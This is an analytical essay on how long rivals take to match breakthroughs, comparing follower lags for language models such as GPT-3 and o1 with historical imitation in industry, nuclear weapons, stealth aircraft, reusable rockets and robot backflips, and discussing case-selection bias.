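Rivals trailed GPT-3 by seven to 23 months, depending on the criterion, and only one deliberately copied it. Meta finished that copy, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities identified nine comparable models that were built earlier, all of which differed from GPT-3 in some way. DeepMind's Gopher was larger, for instance, and its later Chinchilla made better use of the same computing power. Researchers get more attention for a new result than for repeating an old one, so counting only exact copies would miss most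 of the groups that could have made one.

The first publicly known model comparable to GPT-3 was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, a year later. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months ahead of the existing trend in computing power, with a range of five to 17 months. A follower that kept to the trend would have reached GPT-3's scale about 11 months after it. A long lag can therefore partly reflect how far the leader jumped ahead of the trend, even if the result is not especially hard to copy.

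Cottier estimated that computing power made up 87 per cent of the combined cost of computing and salaries. Even so, with one possible exception, only teams of ten or more people succeeded. A lead developer at EleutherAI, the volunteer group that ran short of chips, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the group had enough skill to match GPT-3. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic, because the group never got to attempt a run of that size and find out what would go wrong.

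Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024, the longest gap in Epoch AI's series. OpenAI had not published the model's size or training method. It took them this long even though OpenAI spent much of that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable, so the level they had to reach rose little.

OpenAI disclosed almost as little about o1, yet DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 was still 12 points short on SemiAnalysis' 100-point scale, and an update closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. DeepSeek had earlier research to build on, because by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more computing power to work out their answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within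 about two weeks. If that is true, a well-prepared rival needed very little time to reproduce the idea, and most of the public lag was spent turning it into a finished product.

### Why copying was fast

Followers could learn the general method from publications. Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI released its paper on *scaling laws*, which describe how models predictably improve with size, data and computing power. Other companies then published software for training models across thousands of chips, so later entrants did not have to write their own.

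A developer that wanted to match GPT-3 could also buy the chips, rent computing power from a cloud company, or find a sponsor. EleutherAI trained its largest model on chips lent by CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted its hardware tested. Export controls have since made Nvidia's best chips harder for Chinese companies to buy, though they can still rent some abroad.

Researchers who change companies take methods with them, as when some left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much overall, since leaders pay more and also hire researchers away from followers. But a single hire could matter more in language models than in driverless cars, because much of the method is code and settings that a new employer can try within days.

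Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, which transfers a great deal of ability, though much less to a very small model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated by R1 to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent after this training, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

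The examples contained about four billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs in this way. If MiniMax collected at least ten million exchanges, as Anthropic claims, and each had about 10,000 tokens, it obtained about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in the R1 experiment.

### What a shortage of computing power costs a follower

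In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether such followers can make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. Leaders have an advantage in inventing better methods because they can test more ideas and because some inventions work best in very large models. Followers could copy the leaders' methods, but leaders can also read the followers' papers. A follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

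Followers that copy also still have to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could simply copy the leaders' answers. Training on a leader's outputs is the most promising of the three routes, because it helps the follower much more than the leader. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it makes computing power several times as effective, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Models trained this way may also be better at benchmarks than at other work. To reason well across many tasks, they probably still need to learn from their own trial and error, which takes computing power.

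Leaders can restrict this route by keeping their best models from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. That September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Zhipu's open model was also strong at hacking. The restriction delayed a public equivalent by five months at most. However, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to ordinary customers in June, so this was not a clean test of withholding outputs.

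More computing power does not guarantee a shorter lag. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet in December 2026 its best open-weight model was three months further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may have devoted only a small share of its chips to that model, and a company's total computing power is a poor measure of the effort it put into one model.

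## Surveys and histories of imitation outside AI

A lag of three to eight months, common among language models in 2026, would be short in most industries that economists have studied. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 American research managers how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation. The usual answer for a major new product without a patent was one to three years.

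The managers worked in 130 lines of business, from roasted coffee to guided missiles. The table shows how many industries had each median answer, among the 129 with usable replies.

| Time to duplicate | Typical product, no patent | Major product, no patent | Major product, patented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 67 | 22 | 6 |
| 1 to 3 years | 39 | 89 | 64 |
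| 3 to 5 years | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| More than 5 years | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Not possible in time to matter | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The question counted a copy only if it had "a significant impact on the market", so a single working prototype would not have qualified. The answers are opinions about typical cases, though, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The survey also left out companies without publicly traded shares, and therefore most start-ups.

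### What imitation costs

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield summarises a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating company estimated what imitation would take.

On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. Both periods run from the start of a company's own research to the day its product went on sale, so they include building a plant and starting marketing.

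Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator did. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. In many of those cases, the innovator's patents did not reveal know-how it had from related products.

Waymo's rivals look fairly ordinary by this measure. Cruise took about 0.7 times as long as Google's project did to open a public driverless service, and Zoox took about 0.9 times as long, though neither was a pure imitator. OpenAI took about twice as long to produce its first chip as Google took to produce its first TPU, which looks slow even by Mansfield's standards.

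### When rivals find out

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

A rival can know how a product works long before it can make it. Together, the two studies show why the starting date matters so much. Suppose a leader spends two years on research and three on development before its product goes on sale. At Mansfield's average ratio, a rival needs three and a half years to imitate it, whenever it starts. A rival that starts 15 months after the leader decides to develop the product will finish 21 months behind. One that waits until the product is on sale will finish 42 months behind, and one that waits another year for the details will finish 54 months behind.

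*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long companies take to draw on one another's work. The most common lag is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than the time it takes to hear of an idea, because a citation appears only after the second company has done some work of its own and published it. AI researchers often post papers online without waiting for a journal, which should shorten these lags.

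### What protects a lead

Managers in Levin's survey also rated how well each kind of protection stops rivals from taking away the benefits of an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents that prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Being first | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning quickly from production | 5.0 | 5.1 |
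| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Patents did poorly mainly because competitors could legally invent around them. The drug industry was the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every other protection. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a company can show that two molecules are identical much more easily than it can show that two complicated machines work in the same way. Computer makers rated product patents only 3.4 and semiconductor makers rated them 4.5, so the surveys are more relevant to AI than their age and focus on patents might suggest.

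Secrecy protected processes better than products, because a company has to show customers a product but can keep its production methods inside the factory. Likewise, customers using a language model as an online service, such as o1, can study its answers but not its training process. Google also kept its first TPUs in its own data centres, so competitors could not buy one and take it apart.

Managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's new product, at 5.0, followed by taking the product apart (4.8), licensing (4.6) and hiring the innovator's researchers (4.1). One manager explained that using independent research to work out what a competitor had done could also help a company's research in other areas, which fits the theory of absorptive capacity.

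In a few industries, including guided missiles, duplicating a product was very expensive whether or not it was patented. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the products' complexity.

### How soon competitors enter a new market

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, used historical records to measure how long competitors took to begin entering the market after the first commercial sale of each of 46 major product innovations. That time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

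They attribute the change mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Larger markets also gave competitors more reason to enter.

The interval halved roughly every 24 years. If that had continued for another half-century, it would now be nine or ten months, close to the six to nine months that experts guessed for GPT-3. The calculation is weak evidence because it extends a trend from two averages across fifty years of very different products, but it suggests that fast imitation did not begin with AI.

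Entering a market is also easier than matching the leader. A competitor counts as an entrant even if its product is worse and more expensive, as Chai-1 would against AlphaFold 3. The 3.4 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a leader stays ahead in quality.

### Races between governments

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of technology races between states, with the years in which countries acquired each of six capabilities. These are the first two countries to acquire each one.

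| Technology | First | Second | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
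| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The median lag is only one year, but whole years are a crude measure. The first American satellite followed Sputnik by four months. The first American astronaut flew 23 days after Yuri Gagarin but did not go into orbit. The first American to orbit the Earth flew ten months after Gagarin. Similarly, the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one. The Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States.

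Short lags in this table are weak evidence of fast copying, because the two superpowers were usually working on the same thing at once. Countries that started later took far longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. China first launched a person into space in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and revealed the weapon three weeks later by bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American test.

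The first Soviet atomic bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described in detail to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Few imitators have had so much help. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the country's leaders wanted the American design because they knew it would work.

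The American government itself published the Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry Smyth, within a week of Hiroshima. It explained the main ways of producing material for a bomb and revealed which had succeeded, so a follower could avoid some expensive dead ends. It left out implosion, which means squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, but Fuchs had already described that to the Soviets. The report was still useful to the Soviet project because managers could give a translation to engineers who were not allowed to know about the spies.

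Neither source could supply the plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, purify it, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. The dates of the first reactors show how long this took.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 49 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |
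| Time between them | 31 months | 32 months | |

The Soviet Union took about as long as the United States to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, even though its spies had obtained a description of a working bomb. The spying may still have helped, since a country devastated by war might otherwise have taken longer. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that espionage saved a year or two, which suggests that without it the Soviet test would have come five or six years after the American one instead of four.

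The Soviet atomic bomb resembles AI chips more than AI models. A company that stole the plans for a TPU would still need a factory able to make it, much as the Soviet Union needed plutonium, but it could run a stolen trained language model on rented computers within days.

American intelligence overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and before analysts had confirmed it, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

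### Battleships and stealth fighters

Agarwal and Gort found that competitors were arriving sooner, but Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. They compare Germany's response to the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, and it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on the turbines that made the new ship so fast. Germany still copied the ship within three to five years and surpassed it in some respects. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit, compared with 2.3 per cent of German shells.

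China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had a fast-growing economy, heavy foreign investment and an extensive cyber espionage programme. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that after 20 years its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22.

They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-22 has 1.7 million. Tiny errors can also make an aircraft fail to perform as designed. It may lose its stealth if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

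Stolen plans help less when a product depends on precise manufacturing and on knowledge spread among thousands of people. Soviet spies obtained information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Even an innovator can lose the ability to make its own product. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

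The two examples, though persuasive, can't establish a trend. Another explanation for the longer lag is that modern weapons take everyone longer to develop, including the leader. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, so Germany took longer to copy it than Britain had taken to create it. The American air force took 24 years to get from its requirement for what became the F-22, set out in 1981, to an aircraft in service in 2005. China fielded its J-20 in 2017, according to Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), roughly 20 years after starting work on it. Relative to the leader's own development time, China was faster than Germany, though its product was not as good.

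Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that the most common objection to his argument was that a country with enough political will can find a way. He replied that will cannot replace experience. China had worked on jet engines of the relevant kind since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests in 2019.

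The security scholar Robert Farley raised a different objection, that China may trail the United States in stealth but leads everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software. Their answer supports the claim that a gap existed, but Farley's point still bears on how hard the aircraft was to copy, because if only one country has come close, perhaps few others could afford to try.

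An Asia Times opinion piece estimates that China has since built as many as 300 J-20s, more than the 187 F-22s that entered American service. It stresses that nobody outside China has tested how stealthy the J-20 is. China may have matched the F-22 in numbers but not in performance, the reverse of what usually happens with a small first success.

### Landing a rocket

On 21 December 2015, SpaceX launched 11 satellites into orbit and landed the rocket's booster upright at Cape Canaveral in Florida. Launch companies had normally let the booster, the large first stage that lifts a rocket off the ground, fall into the sea. SpaceX showed the landing live, so competitors knew that night that it was possible.

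After it separates from the rest of the rocket, the Falcon 9 booster turns around and restarts some of its engines to slow down. Small fins steer it through the atmosphere. Even one engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the weight of the nearly empty booster, so the booster can't hover. It has to reach zero speed just as it touches the ground, or it will hit too hard or start to rise again. Some of the mathematics was already public. Lars Blackmore, who led SpaceX's landing work, had earlier co-written papers on how to calculate such a descent.

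| Milestone | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands an orbital booster upright | December 2015 | November 2025 (119 months) | More than 120 months |
| Flies a landed booster again | March 2017 | More than 105 months | More than 105 months |

The minimum lags are measured to the end of 2025. That December, two Chinese rockets, Zhuque-3 from the private company LandSpace and the state-built Long March 12A, reached orbit but failed to land their boosters.

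A looser criterion gives a shorter lag. In November 2020, 59 months after SpaceX's landing, the small-satellite launch company Rocket Lab brought an orbital booster down by parachute and recovered it from the sea. It did not fly that booster again.

Blue Origin was slow mainly because it lacked an orbital rocket, not because it had trouble with landing. It had landed New Shepard, a smaller rocket that briefly goes to space without reaching orbit, a month before SpaceX's success, and flew the same booster again in January 2016. Blue Origin announced its orbital rocket, New Glenn, in 2016 and intended to fly it before the end of the decade, but did not launch it until January 2025. It lost the booster on that flight and landed one on the next, ten months later. SpaceX had made its first landing on Falcon 9's twentieth flight, five and a half years after the rocket's first flight.

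Europe chose not to follow and went ahead with Ariane 6, a single-use rocket. Alain Charmeau, then head of the company that builds it, told *Der Spiegel* in 2018 that the problem with a reusable rocket was too little demand. With about ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year. SpaceX later created much of its own demand by launching thousands of its Starlink internet satellites.

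Reusable boosters are a better example of a long lag after a public demonstration than any of the Alphabet cases. Blue Origin had money and a relevant prototype and clearly wanted to compete, but it still needed almost ten years. The nearest AI parallel is Amazon's effort to train leading models on its own chips, which also depended on a large piece of hardware that took several attempts to get right.

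### Which cases the records leave out

All of these records over-represent successful imitation. In Mansfield's sample, rivals had yet to imitate 40 per cent of the successful patented products after four years. His study accounted for these products by including the innovators' own estimates, but innovators may be poor judges of how quickly others could copy their work.

The histories are harder to correct. A product that never attracted a competitor may not have become famous enough to appear on a list of major innovations. Tables of nuclear powers omit Sweden, Iraq and Libya, which all worked towards a bomb and stopped. As with Argo AI and Uber, it isn't obvious how to count a follower that gives up for political or financial reasons.

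The companies in the surveys also had to build factories and win customers before they could affect a market much. The surveys are therefore a closer guide to taxis and chips than to language models, whose developers can rent computers and offer a finished model worldwide the same day. Patents complicate the comparison less, because the managers' answers about unpatented products can be applied to AI.

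A more serious difference is that the studies measure different rivals. Levin's managers estimated how long duplication would typically take, while most figures for language models give the lag of the fastest follower. If ten rivals needed 6, 9, 12 months and so on up to 33 to match a product, the average would be about 20 months, but the leader would lose its monopoly after six. The typical and fastest times would therefore differ by more than a year, even if AI were no easier to copy than other products.

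## Which features separate slow cases from fast ones

Some determined rivals took more than four years to match Waymo's driverless taxis and Google's TPUs, while rivals matched AlphaFold 3 and the leading language models in less than two. A single feature that explains the difference should appear in all the slow cases and none of the fast ones. AlphaFold 2 is hard to classify because DeepMind released the system after seven months, which gave rivals much less reason to build their own.

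| Case | Computing power | Private data | Special hardware | Physical operation | Permission or proof of safety | Disclosure | Did rivals try hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis (slow) | Unclear | Yes, from driving | Yes, cars and sensors | Yes | Permits | Mostly results | Several did |
| TPUs (slow) | Large in full systems | No | Yes, chips and networks | Yes, in data centres | No | Method, one to three years late | Amazon and Huawei did |
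| AlphaFold 2 (unclear) | Affordable for a university | No | No | No | No | Outline, then the trained model | For seven months |
| AlphaFold 3 (fast) | Affordable for a start-up | No | No | No | No | Method, then code | Yes |
| Language models (fast) | Very large | Some | Rivals can rent it | Rivals can pay others to do it | No | From results only to open weights | Yes |

### Checking the features one at a time

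The need for computing power doesn't separate slow cases from fast ones. Language models need enormous amounts of it, but rivals still match them quickly because they can rent it. A shortage does affect who can follow, as EleutherAI found when it tried to replicate GPT-3.

Even followers with little computing power trail by less than their budgets suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even if those two tripled their spending every year, they would take about two years to reach Anthropic's 2025 level. Yet in mid-2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Computing power could still cause a long lag if a leader used so much that nobody else could rent a comparable amount, but that didn't happen in any of the five cases.

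Neither private data nor permission can be what the slow cases have in common, because a rival doesn't need either to build a chip. Private data may have helped Waymo, but the need for permission in California delayed Waymo more than Cruise.

How much the leader disclosed also doesn't reliably predict how long rivals took. DeepSeek followed o1 within months, although OpenAI had disclosed very little about it. Amazon took years to match Google's TPUs in training, despite Google's detailed papers. Disclosure can still shorten the lag, as it clearly did with AlphaFold.

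Lack of effort by rivals can explain only some of the slow cases. Meta and Microsoft had little reason to hurry with training chips while they could buy Nvidia's, but Cruise, Zoox and Tesla all spent years trying to build driverless taxis.

That leaves special hardware and physical operation, which both slow cases have and both fast cases lack. The main obstacle for rivals was the time it took to get a whole system working, whether that was a fleet of cars in traffic or thousands of linked chips with their software. The price of the sensors and the basic design of the chip were smaller obstacles. Rivals couldn't rent or download such a system, and each round of testing took many miles of driving or a new generation of chips. The table suggests that a match takes years when a rival has to build and run its own physical system.

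### A test case: the robot backflip

An explanation fitted to five cases needs to be tested on another. On 16 November 2017, the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas hopping between boxes and doing a backflip (John, 2017, *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Can Do Backflips Now*). To match this, a rival needed special hardware that worked in the physical world, but no permit. If physical systems make matching slow, rivals should have taken years to produce a comparable backflip.

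It took more than six years. The Chinese company Unitree posted a video of its H1 humanoid doing a backflip on 20 March 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robot's backflip is a leap forward for electric-powered humanoid machines*.

| Feat | Date | Months after Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas does a backflip | November 2017 | 0 |
| MIT's four-legged mini cheetah does a backflip | March 2019 | 16 |
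| Unitree's H1 humanoid does a backflip | March 2024 | 76 |
| EngineAI's PM01 humanoid does a front flip | February 2025 | 87 |
| University researchers make a Unitree G1 do cartwheels | August 2025 | 93 |
| Boston Dynamics' new electric Atlas does a backflip | February 2026 | 99 |

The two humanoid backflips differed slightly. Feng notes in *Robotic acrobatics* that Atlas jumped from a box down to the ground, while the H1 started from the ground. The H1 had less height to work with but needed a small extra jump to steady itself after landing, according to the technology news site New Atlas.

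Videos are also weak evidence of reliability, because a company can choose its best take. Boston Dynamics said in a later article about an obstacle course that Atlas completed one move, a vault over a beam, only about half the time during filming. In October 2026, a day after Unitree unveiled its H2-X robot, one lost part of a leg in a failed side flip on stage (Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026)). The 76-month figure measures the lag to a first success, and nobody outside the companies can say how long Unitree took to match Atlas's success rate.

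### Cheaper motors and practice in simulation

Boston Dynamics gave rivals little help. Michigan Public (2017) reported that the company did not answer repeated requests for comment about the 2017 video. Some years later, Boston Dynamics outlined how Atlas worked, but the outline included no code or hardware designs. Engineers designed each move in advance with optimisation software and stored it in a library. While the robot moved, its controller predicted what would happen next and adjusted the forces and timing.

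Unitree's H1 used electric motors and learned its backflip in a simulator, rather than copying Atlas's hydraulics, which move joints with pressurised fluid.

Ordinary electric motors had been a poor choice for jumping robots because they spin fast but produce little turning force. A gearbox can trade speed for force, but it also makes the joint resist being pushed. This resistance, called reflected inertia, grows with the square of the gear ratio. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia by 10,000, so when the robot lands, the joint can't give way and the impact may break it. Hydraulics avoid this problem and are very powerful for their weight, but they are expensive, noisy and prone to leaks, according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*.

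Engineers avoided the problem by using wide, flat motors that need very little gearing to produce enough force. The mini cheetah's gearboxes have a ratio of 6:1, which multiplies the motors' inertia by only 36. Its designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the motors from parts made for drones and model aeroplanes. MIT News' *Mini cheetah is the first four-legged robot to do a backflip* reports that they planned to present the design at a conference and lend about ten robots to other laboratories. Followers therefore learned more about suitable hardware from universities than from the company whose robot did the first backflip.

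Simulation made it much quicker to teach a robot a new movement. A program controls a simulated robot, earns rewards for moving well and improves by trial and error over the equivalent of thousands of hours. Engineers randomly vary details such as the friction of the floor so the program can still work when the real robot differs from the simulated one. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in April 2024 that teaching a humanoid to walk used to take one to two years and now took a month, according to Sun (2025). The programs are also small. Frey and colleagues put typical walking programs at under ten million parameters, compared with billions for language models.

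The new training method also suited the new motors, because the force of a lightly geared motor is roughly proportional to its electric current, which is easier to simulate than the flow of hydraulic fluid. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the first robust transfer of learned walking from a simulator to a heavy hydraulic four-legged robot only in January 2026, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*. A rival that copied the hydraulic Atlas in 2018 would have had trouble using the training method that later made backflips much easier.

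By 2025 a university could buy most of what it needed. *AGILOped* (2025) lists Unitree's G1 humanoid from $16,000 and the larger H1 at $90,000. In *BeyondMimic* (2025), Liao, Truong and colleagues had a G1 perform cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins, and described an open-source system for training such moves from recordings of people.

Boston Dynamics has since adopted both changes. It replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024 and then announced a partnership to train the new robot by trial and error (Boston Dynamics, 2025).

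### How long Unitree was actually trying

The backflip fits the prediction of a long lag, but most of the delay came before Unitree started work on a humanoid. In a 2025 speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*, Wang said he had been "firmly against" humanoids for years because they were hard to build and sell. In 2022 customers began paying deposits for a humanoid that Unitree had not begun to design. The company began work in early 2023 and built the H1 in just over six months.

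Sixteen months into the 76-month lag, the mini cheetah did a backflip using cheap electric motors, which showed that they were powerful enough for at least a 20-pound robot. Unitree started on a humanoid about 46 months later, and its H1 did a backflip about 14 months after that. By this count, more than four-fifths of the lag passed before Unitree began trying.

Unitree's 14 months make building a humanoid look easier than it was. The company had been selling four-legged robots since 2017 and designing its own motors for them, as Pandaily describes, and its H1 humanoid shares its joint motors with one of those robots. Training in simulation also improved greatly in those years. If Unitree had started a humanoid in 2019, it would probably have needed much longer.

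EngineAI, a start-up without Unitree's long history, showed its front flip in February 2025, 16 months after it was founded in October 2023 (TechNode, 2025). But it could draw on motors and training methods that others had spent years developing.

Boston Dynamics did not show a backflip by its own electric robot until February 2026, 23 months after Unitree. Notebookcheck's *Boston Dynamics' new Atlas humanoid robot pulls off backflip with cartwheel* reports that Atlas lost a hand on its first attempt. The company had to adapt to a new body and new motors, but it had more experience with robot backflips than anyone else. It also had little reason to hurry, since it had written that a backflip might never be useful in a commercial setting. A rival's delay is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the ability, because even the inventor of the feat was about two years late in repeating it on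 new hardware.

Useful work would have been a stronger incentive, but the robots were not ready for it. In August 2026, Wang said Unitree's robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why slow cases cannot show what makes matching slow

The backflip is another famous case with a long lag, so it has the same weakness as the taxis and TPUs. Geddes explains the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) with an example from economics. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments controlled or repressed trade unions, and many scholars concluded that this helped their economies grow.

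Geddes scored union repression from 1 to 4 in a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with more of it grew slightly more slowly. Scholars who studied only successes had missed the slow-growing countries, which had repressed unions just as often.

Driverless taxis, TPUs and acrobatic robots all need special hardware, but so do many products that rivals copy quickly and nobody remembers as breakthroughs. Rivals also matched some hardware quickly in the early space race.

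Adding AlphaFold 3 and language models to the table helps, because they are fast cases. Geddes similarly credits the sociologist Theda Skocpol with including some countries without revolutions in a study of revolutions. But a few contrasting cases hand-picked by the researcher are weaker evidence than a random sample. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that some are much more reliable than others. For AI, a better study would list every major demonstration in certain years before looking up how long rivals took to match each one.

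The year a study ends can also mislead. Geddes describes an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman suggesting that countries eventually learn to control inflation. The essay relied on Chile, where inflation was low in 1960 and 1961, the last two years of the data, and then rose again. Similarly, at the end of 2022, no other humanoid had matched Atlas's backflip in five years, but Unitree matched it 15 months later.

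With so few cases, a feature can fit by luck. If each of the seven features in the table were present or absent at random, with even odds, the chance that a given feature would be present in both slow cases and absent from both fast ones would be 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the seven would fit this pattern would be 36 per cent. The real features are not independent coin tosses, but a perfect fit across four cases is not strong evidence.

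Researchers can also disagree about which cases are slow. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, note that debates about selection bias can stall over misunderstandings about the outcome researchers want to explain. For example, driverless taxis are a slow case if the outcome is Tesla's first public service without a safety monitor, but a fast one if it is the number of rides Baidu provides each week.

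### Physical work or weak incentives

A long lag may mean that rivals couldn't match the leader, or that they had little reason to. The best evidence that physical work causes long lags therefore comes from rivals that clearly wanted to succeed. Zoox's taxi, Blue Origin's reusable booster and Amazon's Trainium chip all had rich backers and still took about six to eleven years. Determined rivals in software were much faster. For example, David Baker's laboratory quickly closed much of the gap to AlphaFold 2.

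Incentives may help separate slow cases from fast ones, because the slow rivals were often not trying to catch up. Unitree, Meta, Microsoft and Europe's main rocket company all had commercial reasons to wait. Rivals that already wanted the same capability were often quick, even when the hardware was difficult, as Nvidia was with its matrix units.

The time a follower spent working on a project can be very different from its lag.

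| Follower | What it matched | Time spent on the project | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | GPT-3 | about 78 days | 23 |
| Unitree | Atlas's backflip | about 14 months | 76 |
| Cruise | Waymo's public driverless service | about 8 years | 16 |
| Zoox | Waymo's public driverless service | about 11 years | 59 |

Cruise had by far the shortest lag behind Waymo of the large American companies because it began seven years before Waymo opened its service to the public. Unitree had the longest lag in the table, mostly because it began five years after Atlas's backflip. Unitree's lag was almost five times Cruise's, but because the two companies started at such different points, this doesn't show that a backflip is harder to match than a driverless taxi service.

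Incentives therefore largely determine when a rival starts, and physical work strongly affects how long it then takes. A rival that waits for a demonstration to start will trail by at least the length of its own project. That may be only a few months for a language model, so even a company that was not paying attention can catch up soon, but it has been most of a decade or more for a driverless taxi.

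Physical work and weak incentives are also hard to separate as causes, because physical projects are expensive and the expense discourages companies from starting. Wang said he avoided humanoids because they were difficult and had poor commercial prospects. Physical work better explains the delay in driverless taxis, since several rich companies began early and still took many years. Weak incentives explain more of the delay in matching the backflip. Both causes slowed the development of rival chips.

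## What the slow cases do to estimates of follower lag

Suppose rivals match 80 per cent of breakthroughs in 6 months and the other 20 per cent in 60 months. The median lag is 6 months, but the mean is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60 = 16.8 months, which is not close to the lag for any breakthrough in the example.

The median doesn't depend on how slow the slow cases are. If they took 120 months instead of 60, the median would still be 6 months, while the mean would rise to 28.8. The median would also stay at 6 months until slow cases became the majority, then jump to 60.

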